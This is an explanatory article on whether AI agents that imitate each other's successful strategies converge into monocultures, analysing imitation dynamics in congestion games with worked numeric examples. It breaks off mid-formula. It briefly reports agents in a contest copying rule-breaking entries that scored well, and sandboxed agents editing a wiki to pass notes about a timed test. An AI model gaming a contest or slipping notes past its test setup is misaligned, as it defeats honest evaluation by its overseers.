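# Whether AI agents that copy each other's successful strategies lose diversity and lock into monocultures

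## What do agents copy, and what counts as losing diversity?

Imitation is one of the main ways a population learns. Copying others takes less effort than working out a problem alone, and it often works. Researchers have studied imitation in animals and human cultures for decades. It now matters for AI agents too, meaning programs in which a language model pursues a task by taking actions such as running code, searching the web or editing files. Many of these agents can read what other agents have done and adopt it. If they all copy and none look for new methods, they may end up with a single method and no way to find another. Whether this happens depends a good deal on how agents choose what to copy and on what happens to a method after its last user drops it.

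Suppose ten drivers commute from the same suburb to the same city centre. Each driver's *strategy* is a route, and shorter trips have higher *payoffs*. Drivers imitate when they switch to a route because a neighbour takes it, and innovate when they try a road they see no other driver using (some models call this exploration, or mutation). Imitation only moves drivers among routes already in use. If it leaves a route with no drivers, that route is extinct, and drivers who only imitate will not find it again.

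An AI agent's strategy can be a written procedure, just as a driver's is a route. A skill file is a text that an agent reads before doing a certain kind of task, and anyone can copy or edit it without changing the model. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) set up populations of agents that could, in each round, revise one of their own skill files, copy the file a peer had just used, or leave their collection alone. Here the strategy is the file the agent runs, and the payoff is the share of a task's requirements that its answer meets. Copying a peer's file is imitation, and an agent's revision of its own file is innovation if it is new to the group. Unlike the drivers, these agents keep their old files, so a procedure may remain in storage after every agent has stopped using it. A strategy can also be much smaller, such as a username or a way of writing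 numbers, or larger, such as the choice of a model and its prompt.

### Where the copying happens

Some agents copy from a shared record of work. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where agents work on open mathematical problems and can inspect the best solutions so far. One problem asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in eleven dimensions. The best known arrangement had 593. An agent named KawaiiCorgi took a nearly valid arrangement of 594 that was already on the site and refined it with a different optimisation method. It noticed that the numbers were now close to integers and rounded them to get a valid solution. Agents later extended the method to reach 604.

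Skills and prompts that anyone can download are another channel for copying. For *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) collected 3.8 million skill files from public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Skills have no central registry, so developers reuse them by copying folders, and 50.5% of the files were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the collection. That figure counts stored files, including any that agents never load and that therefore don't affect their behaviour.

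Agents also copy from public pages that weren't meant for them. In June 2026, thousands of agents being tested at OpenAI found that they could edit a small wiki from inside their sandboxes (the closed environments they ran in), and left one another notes there about a timed test. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) found that newcomers copied their choice of page, their usernames and much of their wording from whatever was in view.

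Finally, users copy each other's setups. Coding agents read instruction files that their users write, and one such file had 88,800 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 8,500 forks (copies of the whole repository) by late April 2026 (Star History, *forrestchang/andrej-karpathy-skills*, 2026). Starring takes one click, though, so stars are weak evidence of use. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined the instruction files of popular GitHub projects and found that only 3.4% of projects with such files shared a paragraph word for word with projects from at least two other owners. This share is probably lower than the 50.5% for skills because skills are meant to be reused across projects, while an instruction file mostly describes one project.

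Sometimes an agent copies a strategy itself, and sometimes a person copies it on the agent's behalf. In both cases the strategy gains a user because somebody saw it in use, so the difference matters little for the population's diversity.

### How agents choose what to copy

Copying is *success-based* when an agent's chance of adopting an observed strategy rises with how much it outperforms the agent's current one. A driver whose route takes 40 minutes will probably switch after hearing of a 25-minute route, but probably not after hearing of a 39-minute one.

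In *proportional copying*, an agent ignores payoff and adopts a strategy with a probability close to that strategy's share of what the agent can see. If seven of ten visible drivers take the motorway, a newcomer takes it with probability of about 0.7. On the wiki, De Marzo and colleagues found that when a page made up a fifth of the list of recent edits, about a fifth of the agents choosing from that list picked it. This kind of copying leaves the shares unchanged on average. But because individual choices are random, the shares drift, and a rare strategy can disappear however good it is.

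*Majority-following* is steeper: a strategy that already has more than half the users gets more than its share of the next ones. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured it in groups of agents choosing between two labels, neither of which was any better. At each step one agent, picked at random, saw everyone's current choice and chose again. For nearly all the models they tested, the chance of choosing the first label was close to

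P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the first label's share of the group minus the second label's share, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the group. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin. At β = 1, and near an even split, the formula reduces to (1 + m)/2, which is just the first label's share, so proportional copying sits at the boundary. Above it, majorities feed themselves. With β = 3 and a group split seven to three, m is 0.4 and the agent joins the majority with probability 0.92 instead of 0.70. Groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo agreed unanimously in all 20 runs, and groups running the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

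These rules are hard to tell apart from outside, because good strategies tend to become common. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had groups of 16 agents search a grid of hidden payoffs for 15 rounds. Each agent saw the choices and earnings of three neighbours, and a choice counted as copied if it fell within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice. Agents running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b copied 77% of the time, compared with 54% for people in an earlier experiment. The correlation between how much an agent copied and how much it earned was 0.25, compared with 0.69 for people and about 0.9 for two statistical search programs. He and colleagues conclude that the language-model agents mostly copied positions, with little regard to payoff. That is plausible, but their measure also counts an agent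 as copying if it stays put among its neighbours.

The agents picked the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first choices, before any of them had seen anything. This is *shared-model sameness*, similar behaviour that comes from running the same or similar models rather than from copying. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes another case, in which 30 agents on one model started a software project at the same moment and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

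The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hiding agents from one another stops copying but doesn't address sameness that has other causes. In the grid experiment, adding one sentence that told agents to choose their first cell at random broke up the common start and raised average earnings by 9.4 points out of 100, but the agents still copied their way to nearly the same spot by the last round. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between "monoculture collapse", which stems from how someone specified the system, and "conformity bias", which arises when agents influence each other. The paper uses "monoculture" to name a cause, but when applied to strategies, a *monoculture* is a population in which all or nearly all agents use one strategy, whatever the cause.

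### Measuring diversity

Behavioural diversity includes both how many strategies are in use and how evenly the agents are spread across them. For example, ten agents split 7, 2 and 1 across three strategies are spread unevenly, because seven of them use the same strategy.

The simplest measure is the number of strategies in use, here 3. It takes no account of evenness.

The matching chance is the probability that two different agents, drawn at random, use the same strategy. A higher chance means less diversity. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered ways to draw two agents, and 7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 44 of them match, so the chance is 44/90, or 0.49. If the same agent can be drawn twice, as some papers allow, the chance is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. The two versions are nearly equal in large populations.

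Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about the strategy of a randomly drawn agent. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the strategies in use, where p is the share of agents using each strategy. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the terms are 0.36, 0.46 and 0.33, and the total is 1.16 bits. Three equally common strategies would give 1.58 bits, and a single strategy would give zero.

| Split of ten agents | Strategies in use | Matching chance | Entropy (bits) |
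|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.27 | 1.57 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 2 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The measures can give conflicting results. When a population goes from 7, 2, 1 to 5, 5, 0, it loses a strategy and its entropy falls, yet by the matching chance it has become more diverse. Where agents only imitate, the number of strategies is the most important measure, because losing a strategy is the only change that imitation cannot reverse. However, the count does not fall until a strategy is already gone. At 7, 2, 1 it is still at its maximum, even though one agent's decision can lower it permanently.

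Measured diversity also depends on which agents are compared. Suppose five agents on one wiki page all write "R4" for the fourth round of a test, and five on another page all write "#4". Each page is a monoculture, but the population of ten is evenly split between the two labels.

Counting strategies also requires deciding when two are the same. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, analysed 137,470 skills. Merging only identical files leaves about 117,000. Their detector also merges renamed, extended or restructured copies, which leaves 56,043. Jha and colleagues add a count by descent, grouping all skill files that go back to the same early revision, because five differently worded files may still rest on one discovery.

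Some behaviour does not fall into categories at all. A point on a grid is an example, and so is a price. Here one can use the mean pairwise distance, the average of the distances between all pairs of agents:

D = 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, summed over all pairs i < j,

where N is the number of agents and xᵢ is the position of agent i. On the grid that He and colleagues used, with 101 cells to a side, agents placed at random would be about 52 cells apart on average. The language-model agents with the random start fell to between 2 and 3 cells by round 15, while the groups of people went from 43 to 10. An average can mislead, of course. Eight agents in one corner and eight in the opposite corner would score about 75, well above random placement, with only two points in use.

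### Convergence, monoculture and lock-in

A fall in any of these measures may be temporary. Suppose roadworks shift the ten drivers from a 7, 2, 1 split across the routes to 8, 1, 1. Every route still has a user, so once the roadworks end, imitation alone can bring drivers back.

*Lock-in* is a stronger condition than either a fall in diversity or a monoculture. It is a state that the population cannot leave under its own rule of change, or leaves only after a very long time, so a snapshot is not enough to diagnose it. Ten drivers who all take the motorway and only ever imitate each other are locked in, even if a faster road opens next to it. If each of them tried another road a few times a year, they would be in a monoculture but not locked in. The 16 agents at the centre of the grid were in a complete monoculture in round one but dispersed over the next few rounds.

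A consensus lasts a "very long time" when agents do deviate but soon return to the majority choice. In the majority-following formula with β = 3, an agent facing a unanimous group still dissents about once in 400 updates. The next agents see one dissenter and a large majority, and nearly all of them side with the majority. In a big group, the consensus flips only if many agents happen to dissent before the earlier dissenters switch back.

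Convergence is not bad in itself. Drivers benefit from agreeing on which side of the road to use, and a note on the wiki was useful only if the next agent could understand it. Agreeing on a good answer is fine too. In the grid experiment, the statistical search programs ended within 2 to 3 cells of one another and scored 97 to 100 points in the final round, while agents that chose at random stayed as spread out as they were at the start and scored 39 to 47. But the language-model agents without the random start ended just as close together as the search programs and scored only 84 to 91, because in many games they had gathered around a lower peak. Telling good convergence from bad therefore requires knowing what the population converged on and what it had tried before, as well as how close together the agents ended.

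In practice, too, copying a leader can spread both good and bad strategies. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, a look back at a contest with a public leaderboard, reports that many entries were small changes to top scorers. This helped strong ideas spread quickly, and others refined them. But agents also sometimes copied entries that had scored well by breaking the rules, and continued with the same invalid approach.

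Agreement itself does harm when a strategy gets worse as more agents use it. Game theorists call this a congestion game, and the standard example is drivers choosing roads. Du (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, gives an AI version in which many assistants, each working for a different user, share an online service that accepts a limited number of requests. The assistants affect one another only through the load they put on the service. If they all copy whichever assistant is currently being served fastest, the option it uses soon stops being fast.

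## How does imitation make strategies disappear in a congestion game?

Crowding should protect diversity when drivers copy each other, because a road slows down as it fills up and some of its drivers switch to roads where others are doing better. In *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games*, Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues (2008) designed a copying rule for agents that share roads or other resources, and proved that a population using it quickly gets close to balance. But they also found that all the users of a good road occasionally leave it in the same round, and the road becomes extinct, leaving no one there to copy.

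### Congestion games and Rosenthal's potential

In a congestion game, each agent picks a strategy that uses one or more resources, such as roads, from a common set. Each resource e has a latency function ℓₑ(x), which gives the latency for each user when x agents use it. This latency never decreases as x grows. In a road network, a strategy is a path from the start to the destination, and its latency is the sum of the latencies of its roads. The game is *symmetric* if all agents choose from the same list of strategies.

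Ten agents choose between two links, with seven on link A and three on link B. Link A's latency equals its number of users, so each agent on it has a latency of 7. Link B's latency is four times its number of users, so each agent on it has a latency of 12.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no agent can lower its own latency by switching alone. In the example, the equilibrium has eight agents on A and two on B, all with a latency of 8. An agent that switched from B to A would have a latency of 9, and one that switched from A to B would have a latency of 12.

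The economist Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every congestion game has at least one Nash equilibrium. His proof uses a single number, the potential:

Φ = Σₑ [ℓₑ(1) + ℓₑ(2) + … + ℓₑ(xₑ)]

where xₑ is the number of agents on resource e. Imagine the users of each resource arriving one at a time, and add up the latency that each of them meets on arrival. For seven agents on A and three on B, this gives (1 + 2 + … + 7) + (4 + 8 + 12) = 52.

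When one agent switches, the sum for its old resource loses its last term and the sum for its new resource gains one, so the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's own latency. If a B user moves to A at the 7, 3 split, its latency falls from 12 to 8 and the potential falls from 52 to 48. If agents make only switches that lower their own latency, one at a time, the potential falls with every move. The number of states is finite, so the moves must end, and they can end only where no agent can improve by switching alone.

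| Agents on A, B | Latency on A | Latency on B | Average latency | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 6 | 16 | 10 | 61 |
| 7, 3 | 7 | 12 | 8.5 | 52 |
| 8, 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 48 |
| 9, 1 | 9 | 4 | 8.5 | 49 |
| 10, 0 | 10 | unused | 10 | 55 |

### The Imitation Protocol

Rosenthal's argument lets agents consider every strategy and has them move one at a time. The agents of Ackermann and colleagues know only the strategies they see others using, and they all move at once. In every round, each agent follows the same three steps:

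1. It samples another agent at random, with equal chances, and looks at that agent's path, Q.
2. It works out the latency it would have on Q if it alone switched, and compares this with its latency on its current path, P.
3. If the gain is larger than a threshold ν, it switches to Q with probability

μ = (λ/d) × (ℓ_P − ℓ_Q⁺)/ℓ_P

and otherwise it stays. Here ℓ_P is its current latency, ℓ_Q⁺ is the latency it expects on Q, λ is a small constant, and d measures how steeply latencies rise with use.

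This is success-based copying, since a larger gain makes a switch more likely. Popularity matters too, because an agent is more likely to sample a path that many others use. The agent needs no memory or map, but it must predict how its own arrival would slow the new path.

In the ten-agent example, set λ = 1/4 and ignore the threshold for now. Latencies rise in proportion to use, so d = 1. At the 7, 3 split, a B user bears 12 and expects 8 on A, a relative gain of 1/3. It samples an A user with probability 0.7. (This follows the paper's analysis, which counts the agent itself among the ten; strictly, the chance is 7/9.) It then switches with probability 1/4 × 1/3, so its overall chance of leaving B in a given round is

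0.7 × 0.25 × 1/3 ≈ 0.058.

The A users all stay, since they bear 7 and would bear 16 on B.

An agent that has found a better path takes it only one time in twelve, to avoid *overshooting*. Each agent compares paths as if it alone were about to move, so if many of them move to the same path, they can end up worse off than before.

Suppose 10,000 drivers choose between a road that always takes 12 minutes and a highway that takes 10 × (x/100)⁴ minutes with x drivers on it. The highway has 100 drivers and takes 10 minutes. If one driver switched to it from the road, the trip would take 10.4 minutes instead of 12, a relative gain of 13%. If drivers switched with a probability equal to the relative gain, each of the 9,900 drivers on the road would have a 1% chance of sampling a highway user and then a 13% chance of switching. About 13 would switch on average. With 113 drivers the highway takes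 16.3 minutes, so everyone who switched would have a trip more than four minutes longer than before.

The protocol prevents this by dividing the switching probability by d, an upper bound on the *elasticity* of the latency functions. Elasticity is the percentage by which latency rises when use rises by 1%, or ℓ′(x) · x/ℓ(x). The highway's elasticity is 4, and dividing by 4 reduces the expected number of switchers to about three. The highway then takes 11.3 minutes, still less than 12 minutes.

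Elasticity is the right measure because the inflow to a path depends on how many agents already use it. Others might sample any of these agents, so a path with twice the users attracts about twice the newcomers, other things being equal. A round of copying therefore raises use by a limited percentage on average, and elasticity converts that percentage into a rise in latency. In the journal version of the paper, Ackermann, Berenbrink and colleagues compare this with protocols in which agents sample resources directly. The speed of those protocols depends on the slope of the latency functions, which can be much larger than the elasticity. Good strategies can also be hard to find by direct sampling when there are very many to choose from, whereas copying spreads the good strategies that some agents already know.

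Percentages are less helpful on a nearly empty resource. If a link has one user and the expected number of newcomers is a tenth, usually nobody comes, but occasionally two agents arrive together and triple the load. This is why the protocol also has the threshold ν. Its minimum value depends on the largest jump in latency that one extra user can cause on each resource while that resource has at most d users. These jumps are added along each path, and the threshold must be at least the largest path total. For links like A and B, that total is 4, the latency of the steeper link with a single user.

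### Why the copying comes to rest

Because agents move simultaneously, Rosenthal's argument no longer applies directly. If two B users leave at the 7, 3 split, each expects to save 4, which would lower the potential by 8. But the split becomes 9, 1, and the potential falls by only 3, from 52 to 49. If all three leave, their expected savings add up to 12, but the potential rises by 3, from 52 to 55.

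Ackermann and colleagues handle this by splitting the change in potential into two parts. One is the sum of the gains that the movers expected, each calculated as if that agent moved alone. The other is a correction for each resource, to account for the agents that joined or left it at the same time. They then show that, if λ is small enough, the corrections cancel at most half of the expected gains on average:

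E[ΔΦ] ≤ ½ × E[sum of the movers' anticipated changes in latency].

The right-hand side is negative whenever some agent can still gain more than ν by copying, because agents move only when they expect to gain. So the potential falls on average in every round until no such agent is left. (Probability theorists call a quantity like this a supermartingale.)

The numbers from the example fit, even though λ = 1/4 is far larger than the proof allows. At the 7, 3 split, an average of 0.175 agents move per round and each expects to save 4, so the total anticipated change is −0.7. Exactly one agent leaves B in 15.5% of rounds, two leave in just under 1%, and three leave in 0.02%. Weighting the changes in potential by these probabilities gives an average of −0.65, which is close to the anticipated change because rounds that overshoot are rare.

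Play ends in what the paper calls an *imitation-stable state*, in which no agent can gain more than ν by switching to a strategy that someone is using. This resembles a Nash equilibrium, except that agents may forgo gains of up to ν and don't consider unused strategies.

The time this takes can be estimated from the slowest case. Suppose only one agent can still improve, and by barely more than ν. It has to sample the right agent, which has a probability of about 1/n in a population of n, and then switch, which has a probability of at least (λ/d) × (ν/ℓ_max), where ℓ_max is the highest latency that any path can have. Multiplying these by the gain ν gives the minimum average progress per round, up to the factor of one half. Dividing the starting potential Φ₀ by this progress gives an expected time of

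O(d · n · ℓ_max · Φ₀/ν²)

rounds. (The O means "at most a constant times", and the constant here includes 1/λ.) This can be very long. When latencies are linear, as on A and B, the paper's version of the bound grows with the fourth power of the number of agents, so doubling the population multiplies it by 16.

It also matters that agents move in parallel and skip small gains. Ackermann and colleagues describe road networks with linear latencies where, if agents instead move one at a time and accept any improvement, every sequence of copying moves from a certain starting point is exponentially long. Skipping small gains would avoid that delay, but only because nearly every state in those networks counts as stable under the protocol.

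### Getting close quickly

The paper's main theorem concerns a weaker goal, an approximate equilibrium, in which at most a fraction δ of the agents are on paths with latency above (1 + ε)L⁺ + ν or below (1 − ε)L − ν. Here L is the average latency over all agents, and L⁺ is the same average calculated with one extra user on each path. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, for example, at least 95% of agents must have latencies within about 10% of the average, give or take ν.

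From any starting state, the expected number of rounds until the population first reaches such a state is

O((d/(ε²δ)) × log(Φ₀/Φ*)),

where Φ* is the lowest possible potential.

The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with Φ₀/Φ* because the potential shrinks on average by at least a fixed percentage each round. As long as more than a fraction δ of agents are far from the average, many of them are doing either badly enough to want to copy others or well enough for others to want to copy them. If many are doing badly, the rest of the population must contain either many agents on somewhat better paths or fewer agents on much better ones, since otherwise the average would be higher. In both cases, the potential falls on average by at least a constant times ε²δ/d of its current value.

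For polynomial latencies, the logarithm in the bound grows only with the log of the number of agents and of the number of roads. Going from a thousand agents to a million doubles log n but multiplies n⁴ by a trillion. The number of possible paths, which may be enormous, doesn't appear in the bound. The bound does grow with the precision required, quadrupling when ε is halved and doubling when δ is halved. The constant is also large, because one step in the proof requires λ to be below about 1/6,000, so 1/λ alone contributes a factor of several thousand. The theorem is therefore better evidence about how the time grows with the population than about how many rounds a real system would need.

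"Approximate" here means that up to a fraction δ of the agents may be arbitrarily far from the average. Requiring δ = 0 would make fast convergence impossible. For example, suppose 1,000 agents are spread over 500 identical linear links, with two agents on each link except for one link with three and one with a single agent. The only useful move is for one of the three to join the lone agent. Each of the three has about a one in a thousand chance of sampling that agent in a given round, so even if agents always switched on finding a better link, the expected wait would be over 300 rounds. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the wait grows at least in proportion to the number of agents for any protocol that samples agents or strategies one at a time.

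The population can also leave an approximate equilibrium after reaching it, for instance because the average improves and some agents now lag behind. However, the proof bounds the expected total number of rounds spent outside such states, as well as the time to reach the first one.

A larger omission, as far as diversity is concerned, is that the averages cover only the paths in use. If all agents are on a single path, each has exactly the average latency, so the state qualifies as an approximate equilibrium even with δ = 0 and ε = 0. The theorem therefore does not rule out a monoculture.

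### How a link disappears

Like any rule of pure imitation, the Imitation Protocol can shrink the set of strategies in use but can't add to it. Agents move to a path at a rate proportional to the number already using it, which keeps them from flooding a lightly used path but also means that none move to an empty one.

It follows that, for every strategy in the game, however bad, the state with all agents on that strategy is stable, because each agent can only sample others using the same strategy and sees no gain from copying them. If the ten agents all started on link B, each would bear 40 forever, even though the first to try A would bear only 1.

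*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) describes Hofbauer and Sandholm's standard condition for innovation, under which an unused strategy should appear in the population if it is a best response to what everyone is doing now. The Imitation Protocol does not meet this condition because agents only copy strategies already in use. But innovation favours rare strategies, so it can keep some bad ones in use.

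In a network, most strategies may be missing from the start. If a route has 20 stages with a choice of two roads at each, there are over a million possible paths, and ten agents can use at most ten of them. Suppose half the agents take the northern road at every stage and the other half take the southern road. All 40 roads are then in use, but no agent will ever try a route that goes north first and south later, because under the protocol agents copy whole paths and never combine them.

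Strategies can also vanish during play, and the ten-agent example shows how. At the 7, 3 split, each of the three B users leaves with probability 0.058 in a given round, independently of the others. The chance that all three leave in the same round is

(0.7 × 0.25 × 1/3)³ ≈ 0.0002,

or about 2 in 10,000. All ten agents are then on A, where each bears 10. Link B would serve a lone user at a latency of 4, and two users at 8 each, but nobody is left on it for the others to sample. The population stays at an average latency of 10 for ever, when it could have had 8.

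The risk is somewhat higher over a whole run, because nobody moves in 83.5% of rounds at the 7, 3 split, and the agents then face the same odds in the next round. When somebody does move, there is a 94% chance that only one agent moves, which ends play at the equilibrium of 8, 2, and a 6% chance that two move together. If two move, the remaining agent has B to itself at a latency of 4, so it stays, and eventually one of the A users copies it. In about 0.12% of runs, all three leave B, which goes extinct, and the run ends with every agent on A.

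None of the three made an obvious mistake, since switching cut each one's latency from 12 to 10, though each had expected 8. The seven agents that were already on A are worse off, as their latency rises from 7 to 10.

Extinction in this example depends on agents acting simultaneously on the same information. If they took turns, the first B user to leave would produce the 8, 2 split, and the other two would have no reason to follow. Even a single remaining user would stay, because it would bear 4 on B and 10 on A. Extinction also depends on chance in a finite population. Earlier work treated traffic as a continuous flow, and Ackermann and colleagues note that such an analysis doesn't have to deal with random effects. In a flow, a fixed percentage of B's users would leave at each moment, so B could become very rare but never empty.

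The example leaves out the threshold, which would prevent these particular departures. The rule requires a gain of more than 4, and each B user expects to gain exactly 4, so all ten agents stay where they are. Link B remains in use, but the population stops just short of the equilibrium, with an average latency of 8.5. Extinction is still possible with the threshold. When six agents use A and four use B, each B user has a latency of 16 and expects 7 on A, a gain of 9. Each leaves with probability 0.6 × 0.25 × 9/16 ≈ 0.084, and all four leave together about 5 times in 100,000.

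A more important safeguard is the low switching probability. If λ were 1/6,000, roughly the largest value that the proof could permit, the chance of all three B users leaving in one round at the 7, 3 split would drop to about 6 in 100 trillion, again without the threshold. But an agent that found a faster link would nearly always ignore it, and the move to 8, 2 would take thousands of rounds. If each B user instead switched whenever it sampled an agent on the faster link, it would leave with probability 0.7, and all three would abandon B in the first round 34% of the time.

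## How likely is a useful strategy to be lost, and what does the loss cost?

Link B could go extinct because it had only three users, and three agents sometimes all leave a link in the same round, which thirty agents would almost never do. Ackermann and colleagues proved more generally that when each strategy is a single link and agents start at random, the chance of losing any link shrinks exponentially as the population grows. They also proved that, under somewhat different conditions, copying leads to an arrangement at most about three times as bad as the best possible one. Both results need many more agents than strategies, but a large road network or a library of written procedures usually has more strategies than agents.

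### From ten agents to a hundred

Suppose 100 agents use the two links, and divide all latencies by ten so that the same split gives the same latency. With x users, link A now has a latency of x/10 and link B a latency of 4x/10. At a split of 70, 30, agents on A bear 7 and agents on B bear 12, as before. A B user who moved to A would bear 7.1. With λ = 1/4, its chance of leaving B in a given round is

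0.7 × 0.25 × 4.9/12 ≈ 0.0715.

Each user's chance of leaving B is 0.0715, a little higher than the 0.058 in the ten-agent game, because one extra user slows link A less. But B now disappears only if all 30 of its users leave together. The chance of that is 0.0715³⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻³⁵, compared with 2 in 10,000 in the ten-agent game.

Later rounds add little to the risk. As B loses users, fewer of them would have to leave at once to eliminate it, but each also has less to gain by leaving. The chance of losing B in a single round is highest when B has 26 users, and even then it is below 10⁻³³. Once B is down to 20 users, none of them would gain by leaving.

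The threshold also matters less in a larger population. In the ten-agent game it was 4, which stopped copying at a split of 7 and 3. With 100 agents it falls to 0.4. Copying can still stop short of the equilibrium, at 79 and 21, but the average latency there is 8.005, compared with an optimum of 8.

### Why a nearly empty link fills up again

The general result is Theorem 9 in the conference version of the paper. It concerns *singleton games*, in which each strategy is one link. The set of links is fixed, latency depends on the share of agents using a link, and an empty link has a latency of zero. Each agent picks its first link uniformly at random. For a population of n agents, then,

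P(some link is empty at some point within poly(n) rounds) ≤ 2^(−Ω(n)).

Here poly(n) stands for any fixed power of n, such as n³, and Ω(n) means "at least a constant times n". If the constant were 0.1, every ten additional agents would halve the bound.

*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* points out that under standard imitation rules, strategies with higher payoffs grow faster, however rare or common they are. Rare strategies get their protection from crowding, because a link with few users is fast and others want to copy those users.

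Ackermann and colleagues formalize this by choosing a low load for each link, equal to a small fixed share of the population. At that load, the link would be much faster than the average in the best possible split. A random start very rarely puts fewer than half that many agents on the link. While the link is above the chosen load, at most a quarter of its users leave per round on average, so it is extremely unlikely to lose half of them at once.

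Below that load, the link's users leave only for faster links. The proof shows that agents on slow links must outnumber those on the faster links several times over. Otherwise, moving them all onto the faster links would give an average latency below the best possible one, which is a contradiction. The link therefore gains more agents than it loses on average, and in a large population the actual numbers rarely stray far from the average. Even summed over polynomially many rounds, the risk remains exponentially small.

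The constant in the exponent is tiny, though. It scales with λy²/d, where y is the chosen share. For link B, y must be below 0.05, so even with λ/d = 1/4 the exponent is on the order of n/1,600. The proof therefore gives a useful bound only for populations of thousands or more, or millions if λ is as small as the convergence proof requires. For 100 agents, the direct calculation is much more reassuring than the theorem.

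Later work finds similar behaviour for other imitation rules in infinitely large populations. *On imitation dynamics in potential population games* (2017) covers a broad class of rules in potential games, which include congestion games. If every strategy has some users at the start, the population converges to the set of Nash equilibria. *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks* (2020) extends this to agents who copy within a connected network of communities, for games in which every equilibrium uses every strategy.

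Results of this kind approximately hold for large finite populations, at least for a while. *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (2026) compares finite populations with a continuous model for agents who copy the highest earner, and the share of agents using each strategy follows nearly the same path in both. But like the continuous traffic flows mentioned earlier, these models can't be used to calculate the probability that a strategy dies out.

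### When the protection fails

If ten agents toss coins to choose between two links, one link starts empty in 2 of 1,024 cases. With 100 agents the chance is about 10⁻³⁰, which is still larger than the chance of losing link B in any later round. The start doesn't have to be random, as long as it puts enough agents on every link. Adding more agents doesn't help if they all begin on one link, as the agents in the grid experiment nearly always began on one cell.

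**A link is more likely to be lost when few agents use it, even if the total population is large.** If ten million agents start at random on a million links, an average of ten per link, about 45 links will have no users. This is why the theorem keeps the set of links fixed while the population grows. The proof ends with the claim that the bound also holds when the number of links grows as a polynomial in n. That can't be right in general, because some links must start empty if there are more links than agents.

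In a road network, different paths can share roads, so a path with only one user can still be slow because users of other paths crowd its roads. That user then has good reason to switch away, while others have no reason to take the path. The argument that rare strategies are fast therefore doesn't apply to paths as it does to links, and the theorem covers only links.

**Fixed latency.** Suppose 100 drivers can take link A, with a latency of x/10 when x drivers use it, or a long road that always takes 12. Link A never takes more than 10, so everyone on the long road eventually leaves it. This loss is harmless until 50 more drivers arrive and copy the others, which raises the latency of link A to 15. If the long road were still in use, the drivers could settle with 120 on link A and 30 on the long road, all with a latency of 12. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring an empty link to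 have zero latency, but they are probably common, since most procedures take some effort even when nobody else uses them.

Given unlimited time, play under the Imitation Protocol eventually stops, and every link still in use is then safe. But some populations keep changing strategies, for instance because agents occasionally copy one that is doing worse than their own. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a game between citizens, who may commit a crime, and inspectors, who may check on them. Under its rules of pure imitation, each finite population must end up with a single strategy, even though the game's equilibrium is a mixture.

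One strategy may take an extremely long time to displace another. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring analysed a process in which one member at a time adopts the strategy of another, chosen with a probability proportional to its payoff. They calculated the average time for a strategy with a single user to take over the population, in the cases where it does. If payoffs don't differ, this takes N(N − 1) steps in a population of N, or 9,900 steps for 100 agents. If each of two strategies does better than the other when it is rare, the time grows exponentially with N. For example, if each strategy earns 2 against the other and 1 against itself, their formula implies that the time roughly doubles with every four additional agents.

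Crowding gives a rare strategy little protection if agents barely respond to payoffs. *More can be better* (2022) studied games of the same type while making payoffs matter less and less for who gets copied. Takeover times stayed near N² instead of growing exponentially at certain population sizes, which were larger when payoffs had less influence.

If every B user in the 100-agent game switched whenever it sampled an A user, about 21 of the 30 would leave in the first round. B would then be so fast that agents would start switching back in large numbers. The chance of all 30 leaving in the first round is only about 2 in 100,000.

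*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) studies such swings in an infinite population with two options whose payoffs fall as more agents use them. Agents sample one another and switch at a rate proportional to the difference in payoff. The step size δ sets how much they switch before payoffs are updated. When the two options are equally good, and with payoffs scaled as in the proof, the population settles at an even split if δ is at most 8. Above 8 it almost never does, and close to the maximum of 16 its path becomes chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting split lead to very different later splits. At δ = 15, an option used by 75% of agents falls below 5% in one step. In a population of 20, that would leave it with about one user.

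The same rule always converges if the equilibrium gives one option more than two thirds of the agents, as on links A and B, but this depends on the rule's details. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) rescales the switching rates in each direction and finds chaos in every two-strategy game of the class it studies when the steps are large enough. Slow, damped switching is therefore one of the conditions for keeping strategies in use, and AI agents that all adopt the current leader's method at once don't meet it.

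### The Price of Imitation

How much a loss matters depends on how many agents the lost link would have served. Suppose each link e has a linear latency aₑx, and let A be the sum of 1/aₑ over all links. If agents could be divided into fractions, the best split would put

x̃ₑ = n/(A·aₑ)

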